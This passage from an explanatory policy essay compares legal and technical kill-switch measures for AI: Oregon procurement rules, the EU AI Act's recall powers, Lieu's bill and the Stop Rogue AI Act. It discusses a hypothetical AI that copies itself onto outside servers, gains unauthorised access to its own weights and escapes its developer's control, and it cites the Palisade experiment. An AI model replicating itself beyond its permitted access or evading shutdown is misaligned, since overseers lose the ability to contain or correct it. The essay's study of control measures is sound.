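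States can also use their buying power. On 23 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, ordered officials to develop rules for the state's AI purchases and consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the rules required a kill switch, suppliers of those systems would have to provide one to win a state contract, but the requirement would not affect systems that the state doesn't buy.

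### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can order a general-purpose AI model off the EU market under the AI Act. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for them. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce serious risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers that do not comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

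This law can cover providers that publish their weights because, unlike Lieu's bill, it doesn't depend on a company earning $500 million from a hosted service. But the Commission's powers are designed for supervising a market. Requesting documents from a provider and holding talks with it take much longer than a 40-minute sermon. An operator who gets a phone call from the hall could act sooner.

### Copies outside the developer's control

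None of these measures gives anyone a new way to remove copies from other people's machines. Lieu's bill comes closest to recognising the problem, because it counts an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. But the secretary's order would go to the company, which could shut down the original and perhaps give investigators useful information. The bill would not permit the company to enter the dentist's server. It would also require the company to preserve the weights, which is sensible because investigators need them, but it means the order would contain the AI without eradicating it.

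Orders are even harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer that publishes model weights but sells no hosted service would probably fall outside the US House of Representatives bill, which also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The homeland security secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, so later rules might cover more of these developers. Even then, a US or EU recall order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

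The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, might be more useful against copies. It calls for the US standards institute, NIST, to develop ways to discover and control AI agents. WLRN reports that NIST's guidelines would help organisations track agents and verify who built them. An organisation could use these methods to find a copy of the preaching AI on its own servers, which it already has the right to delete.

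For everything else, people would have to rely on ordinary law. Owners can clean their own machines, and police can get warrants for the rest. If the copies are in several countries, as in the Palisade experiment, police in each country need their own legal authority. Authorities in eight countries did this against Emotet, but by then it had been running for years.

### Who is behind the attack

Officials may have the power to cut access and still not know whether to use it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players acting as senior US officials had to respond to a wave of attacks without knowing at first who was responsible. RAND ran the exercise four times, and the players needed to know who was behind the attacks before they could choose a response.

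If a foreign government was responsible for the attack, officials could threaten retaliation, and if it was a criminal group, police could arrest its members. If an AI acted alone, there would be nobody to threaten or arrest, so officials would have to look for the computers it runs on. Blaming the wrong country would do serious harm, since that country might be another victim whose help the United States might need.

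A simulated crisis is limited evidence because the designers choose the facts and the players know nobody will die. But the same uncertainty arose after the real attacks on Hugging Face and BadeSaba.

Some cuts can go ahead before anyone knows who is responsible. Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials before it knew who had used them, and the congregation can turn off its phones whether the voice comes from an AI, a foreign government or a teenager. Knowing who is responsible matters most for measures that punish someone or cut off many bystanders.

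### The case against a kill switch

A switch that can stop an important system is a target for attackers. Someone who stole its credentials or forged an official order could shut down a service that hospitals and companies depend on. Lieu's bill reduces this danger by leaving a separate switch with each company, so no single theft could stop every company's system. Operators already have most of these controls because they need them to run their services. The law would require companies to keep the controls working, and companies would have to protect them better.

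Misuse by the government is a more serious worry. An official who disliked a model's political answers could call them an unintended goal and order the company to suspend the model. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force throughout, so a wrongful shutdown could last a week before the department had to answer. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court, and the secretary would have to report it to Congress.

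The US House of Representatives text would also require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or a service's terms. An emergency order would still require a covered incident, but the ability to cut off named users would exist all the time. A church that used an AI account for its own services would have good reason to want a court to review such a request first.

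Another objection is that people may need the system that the switch turns off. Rand Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises similar concerns about businesses that rely on the models. Lieu's bill partly addresses this. The secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to slow a system down or move its users to an earlier version. An earlier version might work for prescriptions if someone had already tested it with the same software.

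Critics can also argue that a kill switch draws attention away from the people responsible for deciding what an AI may connect to and whether to investigate a warning. A legal duty to keep a switch would not have made OpenAI's staff look more closely at the warnings they had in May and June.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the AI industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake. People want to be able to take their foot off the accelerator and brake, he said in remarks that appear in Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci*. Clark's company would have to obey a law requiring an off switch, which gives his support some weight. But he overstates the point, because both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own tests in July, although they did so late.

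Clark's comparison is still a reasonable answer to the objection about responsibility. Drivers remain responsible for how they drive when the law requires brakes, and a driver who ignores a warning light is easier to blame if the brakes worked. Lieu's bill would reinforce that responsibility with incident reports, inspections and fines. Its supporters present it as a modest measure. MeriTalk reports that Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both reject slowing AI development in general and see a kill switch as a way to stop a dangerous system while the rest of the industry carries on.
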